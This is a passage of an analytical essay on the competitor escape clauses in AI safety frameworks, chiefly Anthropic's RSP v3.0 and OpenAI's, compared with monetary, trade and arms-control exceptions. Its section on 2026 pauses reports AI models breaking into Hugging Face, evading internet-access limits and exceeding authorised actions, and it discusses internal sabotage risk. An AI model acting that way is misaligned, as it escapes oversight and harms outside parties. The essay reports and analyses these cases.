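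Two weeks before releasing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, as GovAI points out. The timing is equally consistent with Anthropic's account that the rule was badly designed and with the suspicion that the company dropped the threshold just before reaching it. Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 anyway.

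Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it most fully. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

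Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy was its effect on risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, perhaps for years, and he thought this would have done the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

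Karnofsky also disagrees with a common reading of Anthropic's argument, which is that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would prefer that all of them slow down but nobody wants to go first. He thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise to slow down when all the others do would almost never take effect. He also expected little from the competitor commitments in version 3, because Anthropic can rarely tell how careful its rivals are.

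### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many readers thought Anthropic had rewritten its rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the policy's text had presented the commitment as unconditional, and that if it had depended on other developers all along, the policy could have said so.

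The text supports both sides to some extent. The opening of the old policy called it a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. GovAI concludes that every commitment in the policy was therefore conditional in principle. The footnote does not justify what Anthropic did in February, however, because it applied only if there was such a rival, and Anthropic did not point to one. The company relied on its general power to amend the policy, which would have allowed the same change without the footnote.

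Anthropic had revised its policy to drop a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections and no public definition of the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main page of policy updates did not mention that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up copy linked from that page did.

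The 2026 rewrite was much more open, and some critics credited Anthropic for this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thought officially breaking them now showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. He especially preferred this to changing the policy just before a release.

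Researchers at GovAI were rather negative about Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and they expected the new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, to make its decisions easier to follow. Their main worry was that releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would now damage Anthropic's reputation less, because the company would no longer be breaking a promise to pause. Losing that promise seemed less serious to them because they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

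### Amending instead of invoking

Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used the clause if a careless rival ever appeared. Karnofsky leaned against this. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one listing the safeguards the company expected to build and another listing safeguards it didn't expect to achieve. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anybody, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. Other developers might also learn that a company can drop its commitments once they become inconvenient.

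Karnofsky's view has changed since 2023, when he worked on the original idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's proposal included an escape clause under which a developer would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for advocacy to have a realistic chance.

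GovAI objects to the clause for a different reason. A company that must either show that it adds little to the danger or stop has a strong incentive to find that it adds little. GovAI preferred that a company drop the promise and explain why. But the same incentive exists under version 3, where Anthropic may still rely on its marginal risk to justify going ahead, although a finding of high marginal risk no longer obliges it to stop.

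Invoking the old clause would have required evidence about a rival, but amending the policy does not. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of applying the policy) propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As long as amending is this much easier to justify, such a clause matters only if there is no time to amend the policy.

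The worked example from the monetary model shows why a rule-maker might prefer amending its rule to using its escape clause. Suppose the bank, which loses 3 each time it uses the clause, could instead abolish the rule during a slump without any loss. It would avoid the loss of 3 that year, but it would then operate under discretion, with an expected loss of 2.80 a year instead of 2.15. The extra 0.65 a year would add up to more than 3 in the fifth year. A patient bank would therefore keep the rule and its clause, while one that cared only about the next two or three years would abolish the rule. AI developers have reason to think in short periods. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years.

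The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic kept some firm commitments and amending its policy took effort. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. He argues this shows that the company can't revise its policy whenever it likes, and he would prefer future changes to be somewhat easier. Lohmann's model suggests the opposite worry, that rules may be too easy to change, since an exception that is hard to invoke restrains nobody if the rule-maker can easily change the rule itself.

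### Slowing down while rivals carried on

Later in 2026, both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for the rest of the industry.

OpenAI acted after its own failures. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist explained this by admitting that the company had underestimated what the model could do. In August OpenAI also found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold. The Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September, after an agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access during training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street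 Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

These decisions are a limited test of the competitor clause. OpenAI's framework required it to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, so the August pause was roughly what its rule prescribed. OpenAI may also have had no grounds for an exception, because the clause applies only when a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, had held back its own model Mythos from February to June, according to a post by Amodei quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches.

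No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting models to act in line with human intentions), and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead.

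Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies.

The newsletter Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the whole announcement, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, among the risk factors in the filing for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches concedes that this makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The earlier disclosure also means that the November announcement was only partly new. Products kept coming out on schedule in the meantime, including two new models ten days before the listing.

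Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the delay. The Associated Press noted that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, had estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's threshold for a highly capable model is similar, but it measures overall progress against the pace of 2018 to 2024. Even if Anthropic passed that threshold, it would have to delay only if it had good evidence that it was in the lead or that all its close rivals were careful. A company whose rivals are a few months behind can seldom show a clear lead, and evidence about rivals' safeguards is hard to get.

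The delay was therefore discretionary, and it was more than Anthropic had offered before. In June the company had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches described as a pledge it would never have to keep. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz still concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

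Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe a policy like this would make any leading company slow down significantly and unilaterally. The pauses of 2026 contradict him only if a few weeks count as significant. His case against the old policy concerned pauses that might last for years and push a company out of the leading group, and nobody has yet tested that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That trigger is the company's own belief, which outsiders can't observe.

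### What loosening costs a developer

In the monetary model, the cost of invoking the clause, c, is a fixed number that everyone knows. For an AI developer, the cost depends on how others react, and the reactions so far have been mild.

Anthropic's February rewrite drew more press attention than OpenAI's competitor clause had in April 2025. Even the computer games magazine *PC Gamer* covered it, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The article repeated what Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told *Time*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Fortune* reported OpenAI's clause, but its headline was about another change in the same update, OpenAI's decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a third change,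 which relaxed the testing of modified versions of a model.

Few people object when a company adds an escape clause years before anyone needs it, because the matter is still abstract. Using the clause would attract much more press attention. This may be why a developer draws less criticism for writing a loose clause in advance than for dropping a strict promise later.

Investors did not seem to mind the rewrite. Nine months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI. Customers kept buying too. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter, and attributes the slower growth that some investors disliked mostly to the quality of the models. Demand for AI was rising everywhere, so this doesn't prove that the old promise was worth nothing to customers, but any loss was too small to see.

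Delay did not visibly hurt the company either. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of Amodei's announcement. Some of that gain was probably unrelated to the announcement, because index funds had to buy the shares, which were joining a set of global stock indexes at that day's close. Tech Trenches put the morning's rise at about 7 percent.

Employees could make c larger. Amodei reports that many of the thousands of people who accepted jobs at Anthropic chose it because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. A developer that recruits this way could lose staff and recruits if it abandons such a practice. Under version 3.0, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But the anonymous reports cover only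 breaches, so staff who think the new policy itself is too weak can only argue against it or leave.

### What the law adds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general, and no one else, can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about how it is carrying it out. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

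The law treats the ways of departing from a rule differently. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but to amend the framework it only has to publish the change and explain it. A developer that properly invokes a competitor clause in its framework is presumably still following the framework, so the law does not penalize it for doing so. A developer that reinterprets its framework is hard to punish unless it has also misled the public.

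New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model closely, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must record how and why they changed their frameworks, and give the European Commission's AI Office the updated text within five business days. They also commit not to put a model on the market if they judge its systemic risk unacceptable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the act up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, the first legal penalty large enough to matter to a company of this size, if the Commission imposes it.

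These duties may not reach the document that contains the promises. Anthropic handles its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and version 3.0 warns that its definition of catastrophic risk does not follow any statute. OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and another "for real". A developer with separate documents can rewrite the one that contains its promises without triggering a duty that applies to the one written for the law. Anthropic did, however, publish its reasons on the day it released version 3.0.

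Judged by the worked example, c looks small. In that example, a bank that loses less than 0.55 by leaving its rule will leave it even in a quiet year, and Anthropic loosened its promise in a year when, by its own account, the emergency had not come. But a company that thinks its rule is harmful will also change it in a quiet year, so a low c is not the only possible explanation. Obstfeld also wanted the loss to fall on the person who decides, whereas these fines fall on the company.

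Investors may prove stricter than regulators. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, shareholders can sue if its statements about safety mislead them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company's filing warns that models may develop too fast for adequate safeguards, which could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them. Securities law also punishes only misleading statements, so a developer that loosens its safeguards and openly tells its investors faces little risk under it.

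## Is a racing competitor like an economic shock?

In the monetary models, the shock comes from outside. A central bank doesn't cause an oil embargo by having an escape clause, or prolong one by using it. A competitor clause in an AI safety framework responds to other companies, which can read the clause, guess when its owner will use it, and change their own plans. A race may therefore differ from a shock in who controls the trigger, who can check it, how long it lasts, and whether anybody can undo the exception.

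### A trigger that reacts

A developer cannot make a rival drop its safeguards, but it can make this more likely by speeding up the race. Amodei admits that Anthropic faces this problem. He argues that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that has sped up its rivals may later cite their speed as a reason to loosen its own requirements. Masson and Drazen's policymaker is in a similar position, because his own firmness adds to the unemployment that later makes him devalue.

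Loosening also spreads, because a company that loosens its framework gains speed, which puts pressure on those that haven't, and sets an example. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. Many modelled theirs on Anthropic's and may copy a looser version too.

In principle, a rival that reacts could also make a clause more useful. A company tempted to skip safeguards to get ahead of a careful competitor has less reason to do so if it knows the competitor will then loosen its own, because it can't expect much of a lead. The clause would then work as a threat that nobody has to carry out, as in Christiano and Takahashi's model. But the threat needs to come with a promise to tighten again once the rival does, because otherwise a rival that has already loosened gains nothing by going back. OpenAI's clause contains no such promise,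 and neither did Anthropic's.

### Mistakes about rivals

Everyone can see a war or a bank run at about the same time. But a developer sees only part of what its rivals do, so it will sometimes mistake a careful company for a careless one.

Suppose four developers all keep full safeguards, and each has to judge whether the other three do. That makes twelve judgements. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a rival careless, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent. With an error rate of 1 percent, it is still about 11 percent. The true figures may be lower, since companies that rely on the same rumours would tend to make the same mistakes. A company that acts on its mistake loosens its own safeguards, which gives the other three a genuine trigger for loosening theirs.

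A central bank that mistakes a quiet year for a crisis damages its own rule but doesn't cause a crisis elsewhere, whereas an AI developer that wrongly concludes a rival is racing can prompt that rival to race. This is a good reason for OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has crossed the line, and a reason to distrust Anthropic's older clause, which required only a forecast.

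### An emergency without an end

In the monetary policy models, shocks average out to zero, and a slump this year doesn't make one next year more likely. Real panics also subside, usually within months. An AI system's abilities don't fade, and a rival that has published its model's weights can't take them back. Once a rival has met the trigger condition, that condition may stay met for years.

A rule has little effect if its exception applies most of the time. If the bank in the worked example left its rule in nine years out of ten instead of one, average inflation in the years it left the rule would rise from 0.53 to 0.91 percent. That is close to the 1 percent under pure discretion, so people would hardly benefit from the rule. A competitor clause whose trigger is nearly always met is in practice an amendment to the framework, even if the company calls it an exception.

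Whether a developer can undo the exception depends on the safeguard. It can switch a filter back on in a day and restore the same protection for new users, but it can't recall instructions that somebody copied while the filter was off, or a model that somebody stole while security was weak. The Fed's emergency loans of 2020 took years to clear, but the Fed could expect borrowers to repay most of the money. A cautious clause would therefore make it easier to relax a filter than to relax protection against theft, a distinction that OpenAI's clause doesn't make.

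### When does a rival's loosening excuse your own?

Anthropic's policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" (Anthropic). By calling these risks unavoidable, the policy treats them as fixed, as monetary models treat a shock. Even if those risks are fixed, the argument works only for some kinds of danger.

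Suppose, hypothetically, that four developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they keep full safeguards and a 4 percent chance if they don't. If the danger is that each developer may lose control of its own model, and the four risks are independent, the total risk with full safeguards everywhere is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. If the danger instead comes from people who want to misuse AI and pick the least guarded model, the total risk is 1 percent when all four developers keep their safeguards and 4 percent when at least one does not.

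| Developers that have loosened | Total risk, independent accidents | Added by the latest | Total risk, misusers pick the weakest | Added by the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | – | 1% | – |
| One | 6.9% | 2.9 points | 4% | 3 points |
| Two | 9.7% | 2.8 points | 4% | 0 |
| Three | 12.4% | 2.7 points | 4% | 0 |
| All four | 15.1% | 2.7 points | 4% | 0 |

If the risks are independent, a rival's loosening gives a developer almost no excuse to loosen too. The second company to loosen adds nearly as much danger as the first, so anyone who thought 2.9 points of added risk was too much before the rival loosened should think 2.8 points is too much afterwards. The only other change is that the developer could now fall behind.

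That can be enough to start a chain. Suppose each developer would accept 5 extra points of risk to avoid falling behind. Once one has loosened, each of the others can catch up by adding less than 3 points, so they all do, and the last can claim to have added the least. Nobody is ahead any more, and the total risk has risen by 11 points.

If misusers pick the weakest model, the marginal-risk argument is sound, because once one developer has loosened its safeguards, the others can do the same without adding to the risk. But this also makes the loosening hard to reverse. Once all four have loosened their safeguards, the first three to restore them would each lose some customers without lowering the risk, which falls only when the fourth does the same. Four developers who would all prefer a 1 percent risk to a 4 percent risk could therefore stay at 4 percent indefinitely, like the workers and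 firms in the monetary example who keep expecting high inflation because everyone else does. To get back to 1 percent, they would have to restore their safeguards together.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay "more protective" than the rival matters little in either version. Suppose accidents are independent, one developer has loosened to 4 percent, and a second loosens to 3.5 percent. The second is more protective than the first, yet it has added 2.4 points to the total. If misusers instead pick the weakest model, the second developer adds nothing at either 3.5 or 4 percent. The condition that protects the public is the one against meaningfully increasing overall risk, for which OpenAI gave no number.

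### Which dangers overlap

Anthropic drew a similar distinction in 2025, when it explained why one of its security standards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. In its scenario for chemical and biological weapons, many users get access to an unguarded model, most likely through a trick that defeats the filters for everyone. In its scenario for automated AI research, the danger generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside.

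A novice who wants help with a known weapon is the clearest case of a misuser who can switch to another model. If one capable model gives him that help, filters on the others protect few people. Even here the analogy is imperfect, because misusers may not know which model is the least guarded, and that model may be less capable. A developer whose model is a generation ahead can't argue that a weaker rival has already made the same help available.

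Sabotage from inside is different, because a developer's own system tampering with the training of its successor is no less harmful when another company is careless. No safeguard at a rival could have kept OpenAI's unmonitored model from breaking into Hugging Face. The risks may not be fully independent, though. Developers use similar training methods, so the same flaw might appear in several models at once, and the second company to loosen its safeguards would then add less risk than the table suggests.

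Theft falls in between. A state that wants a powerful model will steal from whichever leading developer has the weakest security, but if one developer is clearly ahead, the state will have to steal from that one.

Of the areas that OpenAI's clause covers, the marginal-risk argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons and weakest for self-improvement, where much of the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system. OpenAI could have left self-improvement out of the clause without much weakening its stated reasoning.

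### The case for a competitor clause

The case for such a clause rests partly on marginal risk, but probably more on what happens to a careful developer that falls behind. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. He adds that when a few recruits tell a company they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company almost always takes more interest in that practice. Earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) presented this as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast.

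The example of the four developers shows how much influence this requires. Suppose the accident risks are independent and three companies have already loosened their safeguards. If the fourth keeps its safeguards, the total risk is 12.4 percent. If it loosens them to keep its place, the total is 15.1 percent. If its stronger position then lets it persuade one rival to restore safeguards, the total only returns to 12.4 percent, so it would have to persuade at least two rivals to reduce the risk below what it would have been had it kept its own safeguards.

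A better argument for loosening is that the developer's research could help everybody. If the fourth developer's work cut every company's risk from 4 percent to below about 3.3 percent, loosening would pay off even if it persuaded no one to restore safeguards. A reduction of that size, less than a fifth, isn't outlandish for a company with a strong safety team. The case is easier still where misusers pick the model with the weakest safeguards, because loosening after a rival has loosened adds no danger, so any influence it preserves is a gain.

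### The replies

One reply is that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei accepts this in a footnote, writing that his strategy still works to some extent, but less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Responding to this concession, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic draws other companies into both races by racing to build powerful AI while competing on safety, and that this does more harm than good if the safety standard it sets is still too low.

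Events in 2026 also suggest that a company can lose several months without losing its influence. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos model, as Tech Trenches quotes him. The company made its record share offering five months after the model's release. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits within hours of Amodei's November essay, according to *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. These events don't show whether a company would keep its influence through a pause of two or three years.

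Influence is also hard to measure, and the company that makes the estimate benefits if it is high. Outsiders can read the benefits analysis in an Anthropic Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, but they would struggle to find a test that could show the analysis was wrong. When a central bank claims to face a slump, outsiders should be able to check the claim against output figures a few months later.

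In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, objects to the order of the steps. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

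Lifland's plan still contains a competitor clause, since a rival's conduct decides whether work resumes, but whoever invokes it must first seriously try to remove the trigger. Anthropic's version 2 came closest to this with its promise to lobby the US government, though it allowed the company to loosen its safeguards before lobbying. Under Lifland's order, China could use the pause to catch up, and the United States would then resume with a smaller lead and less room to go slowly.

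### Other rules that bend when a rival misbehaves

Rule-makers outside AI have faced the same problem. Their solutions differ mainly in who decides whether the rival has done enough to justify an exception.

| Exception | Trigger | Who judges it | Limit | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade safeguard under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | Surge in imports that seriously injures a domestic industry | National authority after a public investigation, then the WTO if another member complains | What is needed to repair the injury | Four years, or eight with an extension |
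| Second London Naval Treaty (1936) | A country outside the treaty builds a warship above the limits | Each member, after consulting the others | What national security requires | 1942, with the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardise a country's supreme interests | The country that wants to leave | None | None |
| EU exception for defence spending (2025) | Exceptional circumstances outside a government's control | EU finance ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | 1.5 percent of output a year | 2028 |
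| OpenAI's competitor clause (2025) | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | More protection than the rival, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | None |

Economists and political scientists have studied the trade exception most closely. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that agree to lower trade barriers without knowing how hard domestic industries will later press for protection. An escape clause lets a government deviate temporarily when that pressure is unexpectedly strong, if it accepts a penalty that the members negotiated in advance. Rosendorff and Milner find that agreements with such a clause last longer and are easier to reach, because governments worry less about committing to terms they may come to regret. Their result is the best general argument that an escape clause can support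 a rule among rivals.

But the trigger in their model is pressure at home, and a foreign company that sells more steel has usually broken no rule. The model therefore fits a developer that fears losing customers better than one that fears a rival's dangerous AI system. As in monetary policy, the government may be the only one that knows how strong the pressure is. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study the trade exception under this condition. To limit abuse, WTO rules normally require a government to wait at least two years after a safeguard ends before applying another to the same product, which gives it a reason to save the exception for when it needs it.

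Trading partners can also retaliate, so a safeguard can hurt the country that imposes it. In March 2002, the United States put tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of steel, planning to keep them for three years. WTO judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on more than $2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush ended the safeguard in December, more than a year early. Nobody has a comparable way to penalize an AI developer for an unjustified exception. Rivals could retaliate only by loosening their own safety rules, which would harm the public.

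The naval treaty is the closest match to a competitor clause. Britain, France and the United States limited their battleships to 35,000 tons, but Japan had walked out of the talks, so the treaty let its members exceed the limits if an outsider did. In February 1938 the three countries asked Japan to confirm that it was not building larger ships, and Japan refused to say. Without proof, they treated the refusal as sufficient grounds, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had in fact already begun a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

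AI developers could borrow two features from this episode. The members agreed on a new, higher limit when they gave up the old one, so the exception was capped however far Japan went. They also asked Japan first, and drew a conclusion from its silence. A developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards could hardly complain if others drew a conclusion from that, and the prospect might persuade it to publish more. The risk is that others would then treat a careful company with a legitimate reason for secrecy as careless.

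The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets each country judge for itself whether it has grounds to withdraw. A government need only give three months' notice and state its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, blaming American military exercises and biased inspectors. The notice period gave diplomats time to talk, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of notice remained, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Neither South Korea nor Japan left the treaty in the two decades after that, probably in part because the United States had promised to defend them. So one rival's exit need not lead others to leave if somebody else protects them.

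The EU's defence exception has the clearest limits. Most governments had Russia's conduct in mind, and Russia is unlikely to change its plans to suit European deficit rules. A government that borrows to buy air defences is also better protected against Russia, whereas a developer that loosens its filters because a rival has none gains no protection against the rival's model. Anthropic's first clause, from 2023, came closer to the defence exception because it applied only where AI itself would help stop the reckless actor.

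### Removing the trigger

If the emergency is a rival's carelessness, developers can prevent it by agreeing on the same safeguards, but a central bank cannot prevent an oil embargo. OpenAI proposed such an agreement in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). It called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit.

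The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what their models do. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom. Mint's *Explained* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects the problem to become urgent soon. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress might then outpace work on monitoring.

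A common limit needs a common measure, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the four words that actually came next. Its perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities, about 2.8, so it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

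A limit based on perplexity has gaps that a company in a race could exploit. Two models' scores are comparable only if both predict the same text, split into pieces in the same way, but developers test on different collections of text. Pachocki acknowledges that training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could therefore build a much stronger system while staying below the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't yet verify OpenAI's scores because they come from the company's internal code.

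How many developers would have to join depends on the danger. In the four-developer example with independent accidents, a standard lowers the total risk from 15.1 to 3.9 percent if all four follow it, and to 6.9 percent if three do. If misusers pick the weakest model, the standard achieves nothing until all four join. A partial agreement is therefore worth having against loss of control but does little against misuse, where the marginal-risk argument is also strongest. The holdout might be a foreign company or a developer that lets anyone download its weights. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for international standards alongside national ones, with common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

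For misuse, developers could agree that the standard takes effect only once every company with a sufficiently capable model has signed. Signing would then not restrict a company until the others had signed too. Like Anthropic's pledge of June 2026, the agreement would achieve nothing as long as nobody had a reason to sign, but a law could give companies a reason. According to The Business Times, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public worry about AI had made safety legislation more likely. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and to let the government halt models too powerful to contain. Such a law would bind the American companies that are each other's closest rivals, but not Chinese companies.

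OpenAI left enforcement open, and its standards would leave room for dispute. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's admission that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Competitors that agree to hold back products may also face antitrust challenges unless a government approves the agreement. But even an unenforced standard would help define the trigger, because a developer that accused a rival of carelessness would have to name the requirement the rival had missed. The standard would still need an exception for a powerful developer that refused to join. The naval treaty offers a model, since its members consult one another, adopt a looser limit together, and write it down.

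## Who should be allowed to invoke an exception?

An AI developer can use a competitor clause without asking a government or a rival, whereas the members of the 1936 naval treaty had to consult one another before exceeding its limits. Central banks have dealt with the question of who may invoke an exception for much longer, and they usually needed somebody else's permission to break the rules they had to follow.

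### Three suspensions in Victorian Britain

The Bank Charter Act of 1844 required the Bank of England to hold gold or silver against every banknote it issued beyond the first £14 million. The act had no escape clause. When the Bank's governor asked about emergencies, the prime minister, Robert Peel, replied that if a crisis made it necessary to take a grave responsibility, he dared say men would be found willing to take it.

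The first crisis came three years later, in October 1847. After a wave of business failures, the reserve from which the Bank could lend fell below £2 million, and bankers and merchants went to ministers for help. On 25 October, the prime minister and the chancellor of the exchequer wrote to the Bank, recommending that it lend more, at no less than 8 percent. They promised that if this broke the law, they would ask Parliament for an act to protect the directors from the consequences. They added that any extra profit should go to the public.

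| Letter | Ministers who signed | Minimum interest rate | Did the Bank exceed the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1847 | Lord John Russell, Charles Wood | 8 percent | No |
| 12 November 1857 | Lord Palmerston, George Cornewall Lewis | 10 percent | Yes |
| 11 May 1866 | Earl Russell, William Gladstone | 10 percent | No |

In 1847 and 1866, the government's letter allowing the Bank of England to exceed its limit on notes was enough to calm the panic. People had been hoarding notes because they feared that the Bank would run out, and they stopped once they knew it could print more. In 1857 the Bank transferred £2 million of extra notes to its lending department, though less than £1 million of them reached the public. Parliament passed the promised indemnity act that December.

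The high interest rate discouraged anyone who could borrow elsewhere and gave those who did borrow a reason to repay quickly. In 1866 the Bank charged 10 percent for about three months. The 1847 letter's remark about profit addressed a different problem, which is that a bank that earns more by breaking its limit has a motive to ask for permission. No AI developer's clause has anything similar, so a company that loosens its safeguards keeps whatever it earns from doing so.

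Peel may have hoped that leaving out the exception would make people believe the rule, but after two suspensions the City of London expected a third. The letter came in 1866, the day after Overend, Gurney & Co., a large lender, failed. In 1873 the chancellor, Robert Lowe, tried to write the practice into law with a minimum interest rate of 12 percent, but he withdrew the bill. A 1928 law finally let the Treasury authorise extra notes for up to six months at a time, and for no more than two years in total without Parliament's approval.

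### Override powers today

In several countries, the law now allows the government to overrule an independent central bank. Unlike the Victorian letters, these powers let the government act against the bank's wishes.

| Country | Who may act | Publicity | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
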